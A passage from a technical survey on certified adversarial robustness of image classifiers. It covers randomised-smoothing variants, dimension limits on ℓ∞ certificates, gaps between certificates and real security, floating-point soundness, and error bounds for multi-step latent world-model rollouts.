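| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

All the zeros lie beyond the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ, so we can't tell from them whether the classifiers are robust at those distances. Increasing σ from 0.25 to 1 raises the ceiling from 0.95 to 3.81 but lowers clean accuracy by 23 percentage points. The radii are small for photographs of this size. At a radius of 1, an attacker could change a single pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about eight brightness levels each.

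## Better smoothed classifiers, and the limits set by dimension and sampling

A smoothed classifier can have large certified radii only if its base classifier recognises noisy images, and ordinary networks do this badly. Lin and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images, with noise of σ = 0.5, and the vote confirmed the correct class for 8.4% of test images. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, the same change raised it from 0.4% to 56.5%.

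### Preparing the base classifier for noise

In 2019, Salman and colleagues improved on Cohen and colleagues' noise training with SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so SmoothAdv averages the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of an image. It uses PGD to find one perturbation that lowers the average for the correct class, then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 from 37% to 43%.

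Denoised smoothing puts a denoising model in front of an unchanged classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the idea, using denoisers trained for the purpose. It certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached by training the classifier on noisy images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this figure to 71.1% without training anything. They used a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. During training, such a model receives images of the form

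√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and learns to recover x, for many values of α between 0 and 1. Randomised smoothing produces x plus noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that by √α gives an image of the right form if

(1 − α)/α = σ².

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], which doubles σ. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the [0, 1] scale becomes σ = 1, so α is 0.5.

The denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier, so the certificate is valid however poor the denoised images are. Poor denoising only reduces the votes for the correct class. Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser once per noisy copy, whereas generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of steps. A single step is faster than multi-step denoising and makes the classifier more accurate. They suggest that multi-step denoising loses information about the original image because it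 adds a little new noise at every step.

The table compares certified accuracy for four ways of preparing the base classifier, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. All four methods use the same amount of noise in every coordinate.

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Noise training | SmoothAdv | Diffusion denoiser | rRCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0% | 56.0% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
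| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 54.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19.0% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 79.3% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 65.5% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32.0% | 51.9% | 48.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.6% | 35.5% | 39.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv and the diffusion system both use extra training data, and Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images. Their diffusion system is strongest at small radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, it certifies 13.1% of images, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv.

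Sampling may account for part of that gap, because Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image instead of the usual 100,000. With σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 requires that at most 3 of 10,000 copies, or about 100 of 100,000, are classified differently from the majority.

Heavy noise also causes the denoiser to add content that was not in the original image. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, found that denoised images often show something from a different class. Fine-tuning on these images trains the classifier to give them their original labels even though they no longer show the object. Their method, FT-CADIS, fine-tunes only on denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly, and adds adversarial training for images whose denoised copies are all classified correctly.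 Updating about 1% of the classifier's parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%, well above every other method in the table. FT-CADIS also improved on earlier denoised smoothing at smaller radii.

The method in the last column, rRCM, needs no separate denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) describes how they train a single network to produce similar internal representations for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify at each σ. With 10,000 noisy copies, a smaller version of rRCM certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion method in their own run.

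Lei and colleagues report that rRCM has higher certified accuracy than the diffusion method at every radius, but they ran the diffusion method with a weaker classifier, and it reached only 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. Compared with the diffusion method's original results on ImageNet, rRCM is better only at radii of 1.5 and above.

### Why one noise level cannot suit every radius

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), so more noise increases it only if the vote share pA does not fall too much. Suppose one image gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25 but 60% at σ = 1. Its radius is 0.77 at σ = 0.25 and 0.25 at σ = 1. Another image might still get 95% of the votes at σ = 1, for a radius of 1.64. At σ = 0.25, even 10,000 unanimous votes could certify that image only to a radius of 0.80.

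Sun and colleagues found that the best σ varied widely between CIFAR-10 test images. With the diffusion method at σ = 0.25, they certified 57.0% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. At σ = 1, they certified 32.2% at 0.5 and 19.3% at 1.0, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 48.0%.

The table above hides this trade-off because it reports the best of three noise levels at each radius. A deployed classifier with a fixed σ would achieve only the results for that σ.

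### Dual Randomized Smoothing

If σ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker's small change to the image might also change σ, and the certificate at the original image doesn't apply to a vote taken with different noise. Sun and colleagues solve this by requiring σ to stay constant near the image.

Let σ(x) be the noise level chosen for input x. Suppose it is constant within a distance R_σ of x₀, and suppose that the classifier smoothed with this fixed noise level has a certified radius of R_c at x₀. Their theorem guarantees the prediction for every input closer to x₀ than

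R = min(R_σ, R_c).

Every input within this distance gets the same noise level σ, so the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier. Farther out, σ may vary in any way. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

The method finds R_σ by treating the choice of noise level as another classification problem. A second network, the variance estimator, picks one of a few levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Smoothing this network gives its choice a certified radius in the usual way. If the choice has a radius of 0.9 and the class label has a radius of 1.2, the final radius is 0.9.

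Each of the two sampling procedures gets half of the permitted error α, which keeps the total within α even if their errors are related. Halving α reduces the radius only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the largest possible radius falls from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

The estimator learns from the certified radii of each training image at different noise levels. For training, 100 noisy copies per level are enough to estimate these radii. The training labels give some weight to a noise level that is nearly as good as the best one. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels that the estimator selects.

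Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 22.58 seconds on average, about 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale, an earlier method with input-dependent noise, uses the largest noise level that can certify the image.

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
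| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Multiscale is better at the largest ImageNet radius, which is above 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

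Fixed noise of σ = 0.5 beats the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning. The dual method does better only at larger radii, where the fixed level certifies nothing because of the sampling ceiling. The dual method therefore suits a system that needs some large certificates without the low clean accuracy of σ = 1. For a single known radius below 1.5, a well-chosen fixed σ is simpler and more accurate.

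The same theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the estimator can send each image to a specialist network. Replacing these networks with better ones improves the whole system and requires retraining only the estimator.

### Cheaper certificates and their weaker guarantees

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the standard way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* instead trains another network to predict the vote shares directly. A single calibration on held-out images then turns these predictions into radii. The radii are guaranteed with high probability, provided future images resemble the calibration images.

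Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces most of the noisy runs with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates everything before the final layer by a linear function. Normally distributed input noise then gives normally distributed logits. A further approximation turns these into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from it, which takes much less compute than running the network 100,000 times, and puts the resulting vote share into the usual formula.

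This cuts the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certification with a compact network takes 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

But the statistical bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the second approximation is accurate when the logits vary little, but they do not use this result to correct the radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28.

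In Lin and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, actual sampling at σ = 0.5 confirmed the correct class for 8.4% of images, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4%, and 75.2% at a radius of 1.0. The standard theorem applies to the network's actual vote under noise, so it does not support these larger figures. Until someone bounds the approximation error, the method's radii are better understood as fast estimates, although Lin and colleagues describe it as preserving formal guarantees.

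The quick test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, described earlier, limits false approvals only on average over future images, though this limit holds even under attack. The test can, for example, approve a prediction when the network's confidence exceeds a tuned threshold.

The smoothing theorem itself supplies the allowance for attacks. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and α = 5%, the false-approval rate on noisy but unattacked images must be below

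Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%.

A perturbation within the radius can then raise the rate to at most 5%. The calculation is the same as for an attacker trying to shift a vote, except that the average is over images as well as noise.

This guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a rate above 5%. It no longer holds if the images in use come from a different source than the calibration images. A safer variant runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. It approved 72.35% of ImageNet images with an average of 829 network runs instead of 2,000. Approvals from the quick test still have only the average guarantee.

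### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ ball, but a small one. If every one of d coordinates changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. An ImageNet image at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same ℓ2 radius guarantees only about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness level. Guaranteeing robustness to a change of one full level in every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

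At small radii on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ certificates converted from ℓ2 are competitive with certified training. Carlini and colleagues report 65.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and this also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verification-competition network discussed earlier certifies 66.04% at the same ℓ∞ radius. The smoothed classifier has much higher clean accuracy, 91.2% against 83.54%, but it uses a large transformer pretrained on other images, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

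The comparison reverses at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74. SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255, whereas none of the smoothing methods in the first table reaches 40% on CIFAR-10 even at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0.

A different noise distribution might be expected to suit ℓ∞ attacks better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the possible gain is limited. They consider noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the top two classes, with p₁ at least one half. The largest ℓ∞ radius that such noise can certify from these shares is at most

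σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that adds the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε shifts the total by εd. A shift of a few standard deviations is enough to change the vote, so the attacker needs an ε of only a few times σ/√d.

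With vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 7.07σ/√d, while ordinary Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d. The best possible noise of this kind could therefore certify a radius at most about three times as large. Some choices are much worse, and Kumar and colleagues prove that the ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/d for noise spread uniformly over a box.

Increasing σ in proportion to √d would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, and that much noise would obscure the image.

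Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a more general limit. In high dimensions, no smoothing distribution can give useful certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius larger than a constant times 1/√d, even if the distribution changes arbitrarily from input to input. The limit therefore also applies to Dual Randomized Smoothing, whatever noise levels it uses.

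The shape of the noise does matter for other perturbations. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise works well under an ℓ1 bound, which limits the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 40% to 49%.

Both impossibility results assume that the certifier uses only the class probabilities under noise. They show that some classifier with the same probabilities is vulnerable at larger radii, but the network being certified may be far more robust. A certifier with more information could, in principle, prove that it is.

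### Attempts to get round the limit

A second noise distribution can provide some of that information. The earlier one-input classifier, which outputs "no" only near zero, had a 54% "yes" vote at zero with σ = 1. This certified a radius of only 0.1, because the worst case with the same vote is a half-space classifier whose boundary is that close. At σ = 2, the half-space classifier would get a 52% "yes" vote, but the real classifier gets 76%, so sampling at both noise levels rules out that worst case.

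In 2022, Li, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate called double sampling. They proved that the ℓ2 radius can grow like √d, which would cancel the shrinkage in the conversion to ℓ∞. The proof requires the base classifier to be right on nearly all noisy copies within a certain distance of the image, so this growth is not guaranteed for every network.

Other methods add noise in fewer dimensions. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller images with no pixels in common. Despite the name, this is unrelated to the method of Sun and colleagues. Each half has its own classifier and its own noise, and the system adds the two sets of vote shares. If the correct class has shares p and q in the two halves, the certified ℓ2 radius is

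(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = q = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.64, compared with 1.16 for ordinary smoothing at the same share. The radius is √2 times as large because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the halves. But each classifier receives only half the pixels, which makes a share of 0.99 harder to reach.

Xia and colleagues state that the limit on the ℓ2 radius falls like 1/√d for ordinary smoothing and like 1/√m + 1/√n for their method, where m and n are the sizes of the two halves. When m = n, both limits fall at the same rate. This is consistent with the dimension-free ℓ2 formula, because their limit is proportional to the total length of the noise divided by √d. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per coordinate has a length of about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the limit is about 5σ. The radius falls with dimension only if σ is reduced, as in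 their illustration with σ = 1/√d.

Projected randomised smoothing, which Pfrommer and colleagues introduced in 2023, first reduces the image to a lower-dimensional representation. Perturbations that the projection removes entirely cannot affect the vote, so the certified region can be enormous in those directions. But an ℓ∞ attacker can choose a perturbation that the projection preserves. For instance, if the representation keeps the image's average brightness, a change of ε to every pixel keeps its full ℓ2 length of ε√d. The volume of the certified region can therefore grow greatly without improving the worst-case ℓ∞ radius.

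Another idea is to discard noisy copies that fall outside a chosen set, such as the set of plausible inputs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* shows that if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the vote shares among the remaining copies can go into the usual formula. For other sets, those shares alone do not guarantee any positive radius. A certifier can still use shares of all the copies, as in the correction described earlier for AuditVotes.

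In tests of the released AuditVotes model on CIFAR-10, the invalid calculation gives 60.07% at a radius of 0.5. A valid certificate for the same filtered classifier gives 32.02%, less than the 39.17% without any filter. In a separate check of 128 images, 12 had a confirmed label change inside the radius that the invalid calculation had certified. A different, non-convex filter with a special proof came closer to ordinary smoothing, certifying 892 of 2,000 images at a radius of 0.2, compared with 948 without the filter.

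Filtering does not remove the dependence on dimension either. Even for a convex set, the ℓ2 radius comes from the usual formula, and converting it to an ℓ∞ radius still means dividing by √d. Of these approaches, only double sampling uses the kind of extra information that could overcome the limit. Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks avoid the limit by using the network's weights. This lets them certify more images than smoothing does at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but they have not matched smoothing on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

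## What a certificate leaves unprotected

A robustness certificate rules out only a change of label within a stated distance of one input. The label may still be wrong, and an attacker may have other ways to cause harm. In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that describing certificates as guarantees gives users a false sense of security. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already answered several of these objections in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp means the family of norms that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

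### Certificates for wrong labels and attacked inputs

A certificate gives a distance within which an input can change without changing the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote on every input. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 0.34 everywhere, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Certified accuracy would reveal this because it counts only correct predictions, but measuring it requires correct labels, which are not available for new inputs after deployment. Similarly, a certified prediction from a learned dynamics model may still differ from what happens in the real environment.

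An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and outputs "yes" above zero and "no" below it, and the certifier finds the exact distance to the boundary. An attacker who moves an input from 0.3 to −0.7 changes the label to "no", with a certified radius of 0.7. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input.

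Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the system accepts a prediction only if its certified radius is at least ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that the original input then has the same label as any altered input the system accepts, because the original lies inside the certified ball around the altered one. With ε = 0.5, the attacker in the example could get only as far as −0.2, where the system rejects the input because the certified radius is only 0.2. The move to −0.7 works because it is twice as long as the assumed limit.

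Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, so the two papers agree on the mathematics. They differ on how far a deployer can rely on an attacker staying within that limit, which no certificate can establish.

### From a test set to the input in use

Published certified accuracy is an average over test images. Mangal and colleagues prove that the same average, taken over all inputs from a given source, is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within radius ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

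Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates the average certified accuracy on new images from the same source. The CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If nobody used those images to tune the network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies with 95% confidence that the average is at least 64.8%.

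Even an exact average gives no guarantee for a particular new image. To give one, the system must compute a certificate when the image arrives, and reject the image or pass it to a person if it finds none. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing, linear relaxation and exact solvers too slow for this. They recommend Lipschitz bounds, because the network's owner can compute the constant once and then only compare each input's margin with a threshold. Interval bound propagation is also fast enough, but is useful only on networks trained for it.

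Such a check gives attackers a new target. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) forced certified classifiers to reject inputs they could otherwise have classified correctly. In the one-input example, moving an input from 0.7 to 0.3 leaves the label correct but reduces the certified radius below the required 0.5. To be safe from this attack, an input must start at least 2ε from the boundary.

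### Changes that a norm ball does not describe

Many harmless-looking changes lie far outside any norm ball that current methods can certify. For example, if the left half of a CIFAR-sized image is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right changes 96 colour values across their full range, a Euclidean distance of about 9.8. Physical attacks are also hard to describe as small pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues cite eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. In another respect, a norm ball overstates the attacker's power by allowing complete control over every pixel value.

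Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate for one norm converts poorly to another, and that an attacker can exploit this, for example by changing every pixel slightly when the certificate is for ℓ2.

Mangal and colleagues reply that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that "looks the same to a person" has no formal definition. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both at once.

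Some visual changes, such as rotations and shifts, do have a simple mathematical description. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) add noise to the angle of rotation or the distance of a shift, and take a vote over the classifier's predictions on the transformed images. The usual randomised smoothing formula then gives a certified range of angles. If one class gets 90% of the vote when the random angles have a standard deviation of 30°, the range is 38° in either direction.

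The proof assumes that two rotations in a row are equivalent to one rotation by the total angle. This is not true of digital images, because each rotation interpolates new pixel values, so turning an image by 20° and back does not restore it. Fischer and colleagues bound the size of this error and add a second layer of smoothing, with ordinary pixel noise, that tolerates it.

One version of the method estimates the error bound from training images, so its guarantee holds on average for images from the same source. It certified 73% accuracy for rotations of up to 30° in either direction on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Another version uses interval arithmetic to enclose every original that could have produced a given image, so its guarantee applies to that particular image. Neither version covers an attacker who rotates the image and also puts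 a sticker on the object.

### Attackers, users and research code

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a certificate to skip the certified ball and search beyond it, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Publishing a certificate does not weaken protection inside the ball, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the radius. It can make attacks outside the ball easier to find, although an attacker who has the network's weights could compute the certificate anyway.

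They also worry more broadly about "security theatre", in which deployers trust the certificate and neglect other protections. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they answer that it may make deployers complacent. They argue by comparison with privacy guarantees and give no case of a certificate having this effect. Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, so there had been little opportunity for such complacency to arise.

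The practical complaints are harder to dismiss. Cullen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require, and that the annual verification competition excludes randomised smoothing. They add that a radius of 2 means little to users who don't know how far apart the classes in their data are, and that research code is seldom fit for secure systems.

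Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) give an example of the last problem in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They tested GloRo, a published certifier based on Lipschitz constants, on an MNIST network with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but a bug made GloRo compute a far smaller one. GloRo then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

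They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets a mathematical specification. It calculates with exact fractions, which also avoids a rounding error that made GloRo compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights.

### Rounding errors in deterministic certificates

Computers store most numbers as floating-point values, with about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, and round the result of each operation. Rounding can increase a certified radius enough that it extends past the decision boundary.

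Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for perturbations just inside computed radii that change the label. For linear classifiers, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, so the search should never succeed. On random high-dimensional linear classifiers, it succeeded about half the time when the perturbation's length was rounded, as the radius was, and about 5% of the time when the true length had to be within the radius.

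They also tested an ordinary MNIST network with an optimisation solver that is exact in theory. The solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 radii at which they had already found an adversarial example. These tests used the rounded length of each perturbation, so some of the failures may come from that measurement rather than from the solver.

Many violations are tiny, but subtracting a fixed safety margin does not reliably fix them, because the error grows with the size of the values and the number of operations. In one artificial linear model with inputs in the billions, the radius was wrong by as much as 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead calculate an interval for the radius, using interval arithmetic that rounds outwards, and report its lower end. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

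Outward rounding makes the certificate valid for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds, so its output may still fall outside the certified bounds. In double precision, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 equals 1, whereas (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ equals 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is not representable and rounds to 2⁵³. A verifier that uses the first order gets the interval [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a deployed network would get using the second.

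Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the deployed result only if the verifier knows which order of operations gives the most extreme values. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as one workaround. Xie and Alanwar recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding but state that the guarantees do not extend to a deployed single-precision network.

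### Rounding errors in randomised smoothing

Smoothing has a different problem, because rounding can leave traces of the original pixel value in a noisy copy. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that tests for such traces. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the input.

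Noisy copies of 210/255 almost always pass this test, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the vote changes at 0, only 0.82 away. The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs. Rounding can almost eliminate that overlap in an image with thousands of values.

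Voráček and Hein used the same trick to get 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew a regulator's test images could use such a classifier to cheat. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary smoothed networks.

Their repair rounds all noisy pixels to a fixed grid of brightness levels before the network sees them. The certifier draws these levels directly, using random integers and probabilities calculated to high precision, so it never adds noise to a pixel in floating point. Certified accuracy hardly changes. The time per CIFAR-10 image rises from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds if all images share the same noise samples, and to 31.70 seconds if each image gets new ones. Sharing noise is fine for a test set, but a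 deployed system needs noise that an attacker cannot predict.

Jin and colleagues also reported breaking smoothing certificates on MNIST with a success rate of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this, and they suggest that some of the apparent successes were due to sampling luck. The guarantee applies to the exact vote, so fooling the base network or changing the majority in one small sample of votes does not disprove it. A valid counterexample needs enough samples to show with high confidence that the result of the exact vote has changed.

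### What attack-based testing cannot establish

A stronger attack can lower the accuracy measured by an attack-based test, but no attack within the perturbation set can push accuracy below the certified level, provided the proof also covers the deployed network's arithmetic.

A certificate can also help with a single input of unknown origin, which an attacker may have altered. An attack-based check might search around the input and find no change of label, yet miss the original input even if it has a different label. A certificate with a radius of at least ε rules this out if the attacker can move the input by no more than ε.

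## What has to be certified in a multi-step latent rollout

A certificate for a single pass through the network does not cover a latent rollout, where a small change to the first image can grow at every step. A rollout that hardly changes when the image does may still mispredict the real world, so whoever issues a certificate has to state which of these problems it rules out.

### Four different guarantees

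Let E be the encoder, F the transition model and π the policy, which chooses an action from the latent state. From an observation o₀, they produce the rollout

z₀ = E(o₀), aₜ = π(zₜ), zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ).

An attacker replaces o₀ with some o₀′ within distance r, and the same equations produce a second rollout, z₀′, z₁′ and so on. The table lists four guarantees that a designer might want for every allowed o₀′.

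| Guarantee | What it states | Extra assumption needed to derive it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stable encoding | z₀′ stays close to z₀ | – |
| Stable rollout | z_k′ stays close to z_k at every step k up to the horizon | A limit on how much one step stretches distances |
| Acceptable decisions | The actions stay within an allowed set, or the predicted return stays above a set level | A limit on how sharply actions or rewards change with the latent state |
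| Safe system | The real system never enters an unsafe state | A limit on the model's error about the world |

A stable encoding does not ensure a stable rollout. If F multiplies every distance by 10, a shift of 0.001 in the first latent state becomes a shift of 1 after three steps.

A stable rollout also does not ensure acceptable decisions. Suppose a policy steers left when one latent coordinate is negative and right otherwise. Moving that coordinate from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the action, but if steering has little effect in the model, the two rollouts still stay close.

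The last gap is the widest. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector satisfies the first three rows perfectly, because the rollouts and actions are the same whatever the attacker does, but a car using it could not react to obstacles.

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), a learned function estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner limits how fast that estimate may fall at each step. A plan labelled "certified" meets this condition in the model's own rollout. The paper is explicit that if the model misjudges where the hazard will be, the real robot can still hit it.

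Guarantees further down the table are more useful, but a proof does not have to establish them in order. For instance, a policy may be insensitive to the latent directions that a perturbation changes most, so its actions can stay the same even if the rollout changes a lot.

### How an error grows over k steps

Suppose that one step of the rollout, including the policy's choice of action, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Let eₜ be the distance between zₜ′ and zₜ. If the attacker changes only the first observation, then eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ, and after k steps

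e_k ≤ L^k · e₀.

An ordinary certificate for the encoder, such as one from interval bounds, can supply e₀.

A running agent receives a new image at every step, and an attacker may alter all of them. If each altered image adds at most ε to the latent error, then eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + ε. Two steps give L²e₀ + Lε + ε, and k steps give

e_k ≤ L^k · e₀ + ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = L^k · e₀ + ε(1 − L^k)/(1 − L).

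For L = 1, the sum is simply kε. The table shows the two parts of the bound separately.

| L | Initial error after 10 steps | Initial error after 50 steps | Added errors after 10 steps | Added errors after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35e₀ | 0.005e₀ | 6.5ε | 9.9ε |
| 1 | e₀ | e₀ | 10ε | 50ε |
| 1.1 | 2.6e₀ | 117e₀ | 16ε | about 1,160ε |

With L = 0.9, the added errors never exceed 10ε, however long the rollout. With L = 1.1, the bound soon becomes useless.

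The policy can change L a great deal. For example, the one-dimensional model F(z, a) = 0.9z + 0.5a contracts if the actions are fixed in advance, but with the policy a = 0.4z, each step multiplies z by 1.1.

A policy can also stabilise a model. With F(z, a) = 1.1z + 0.5a and π(z) = −0.4z, each step multiplies z by 0.9. But a verifier that combines separate Lipschitz constants for F and π gets 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3, because Lipschitz constants don't depend on sign. Over 50 steps, its bound on an initial error grows about 500,000 times, while the error itself shrinks to 0.5% of its original size. Interval bounds can lose the same cancellation, and enclosing the states in a new box at every step can add further growth.

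### Stability of the model and accuracy about the world

The same formula also applies when we compare the model's rollout with what really happens, rather than with another rollout of the same model. The error added at each step is then the model's one-step prediction error, which exists even without an attacker.

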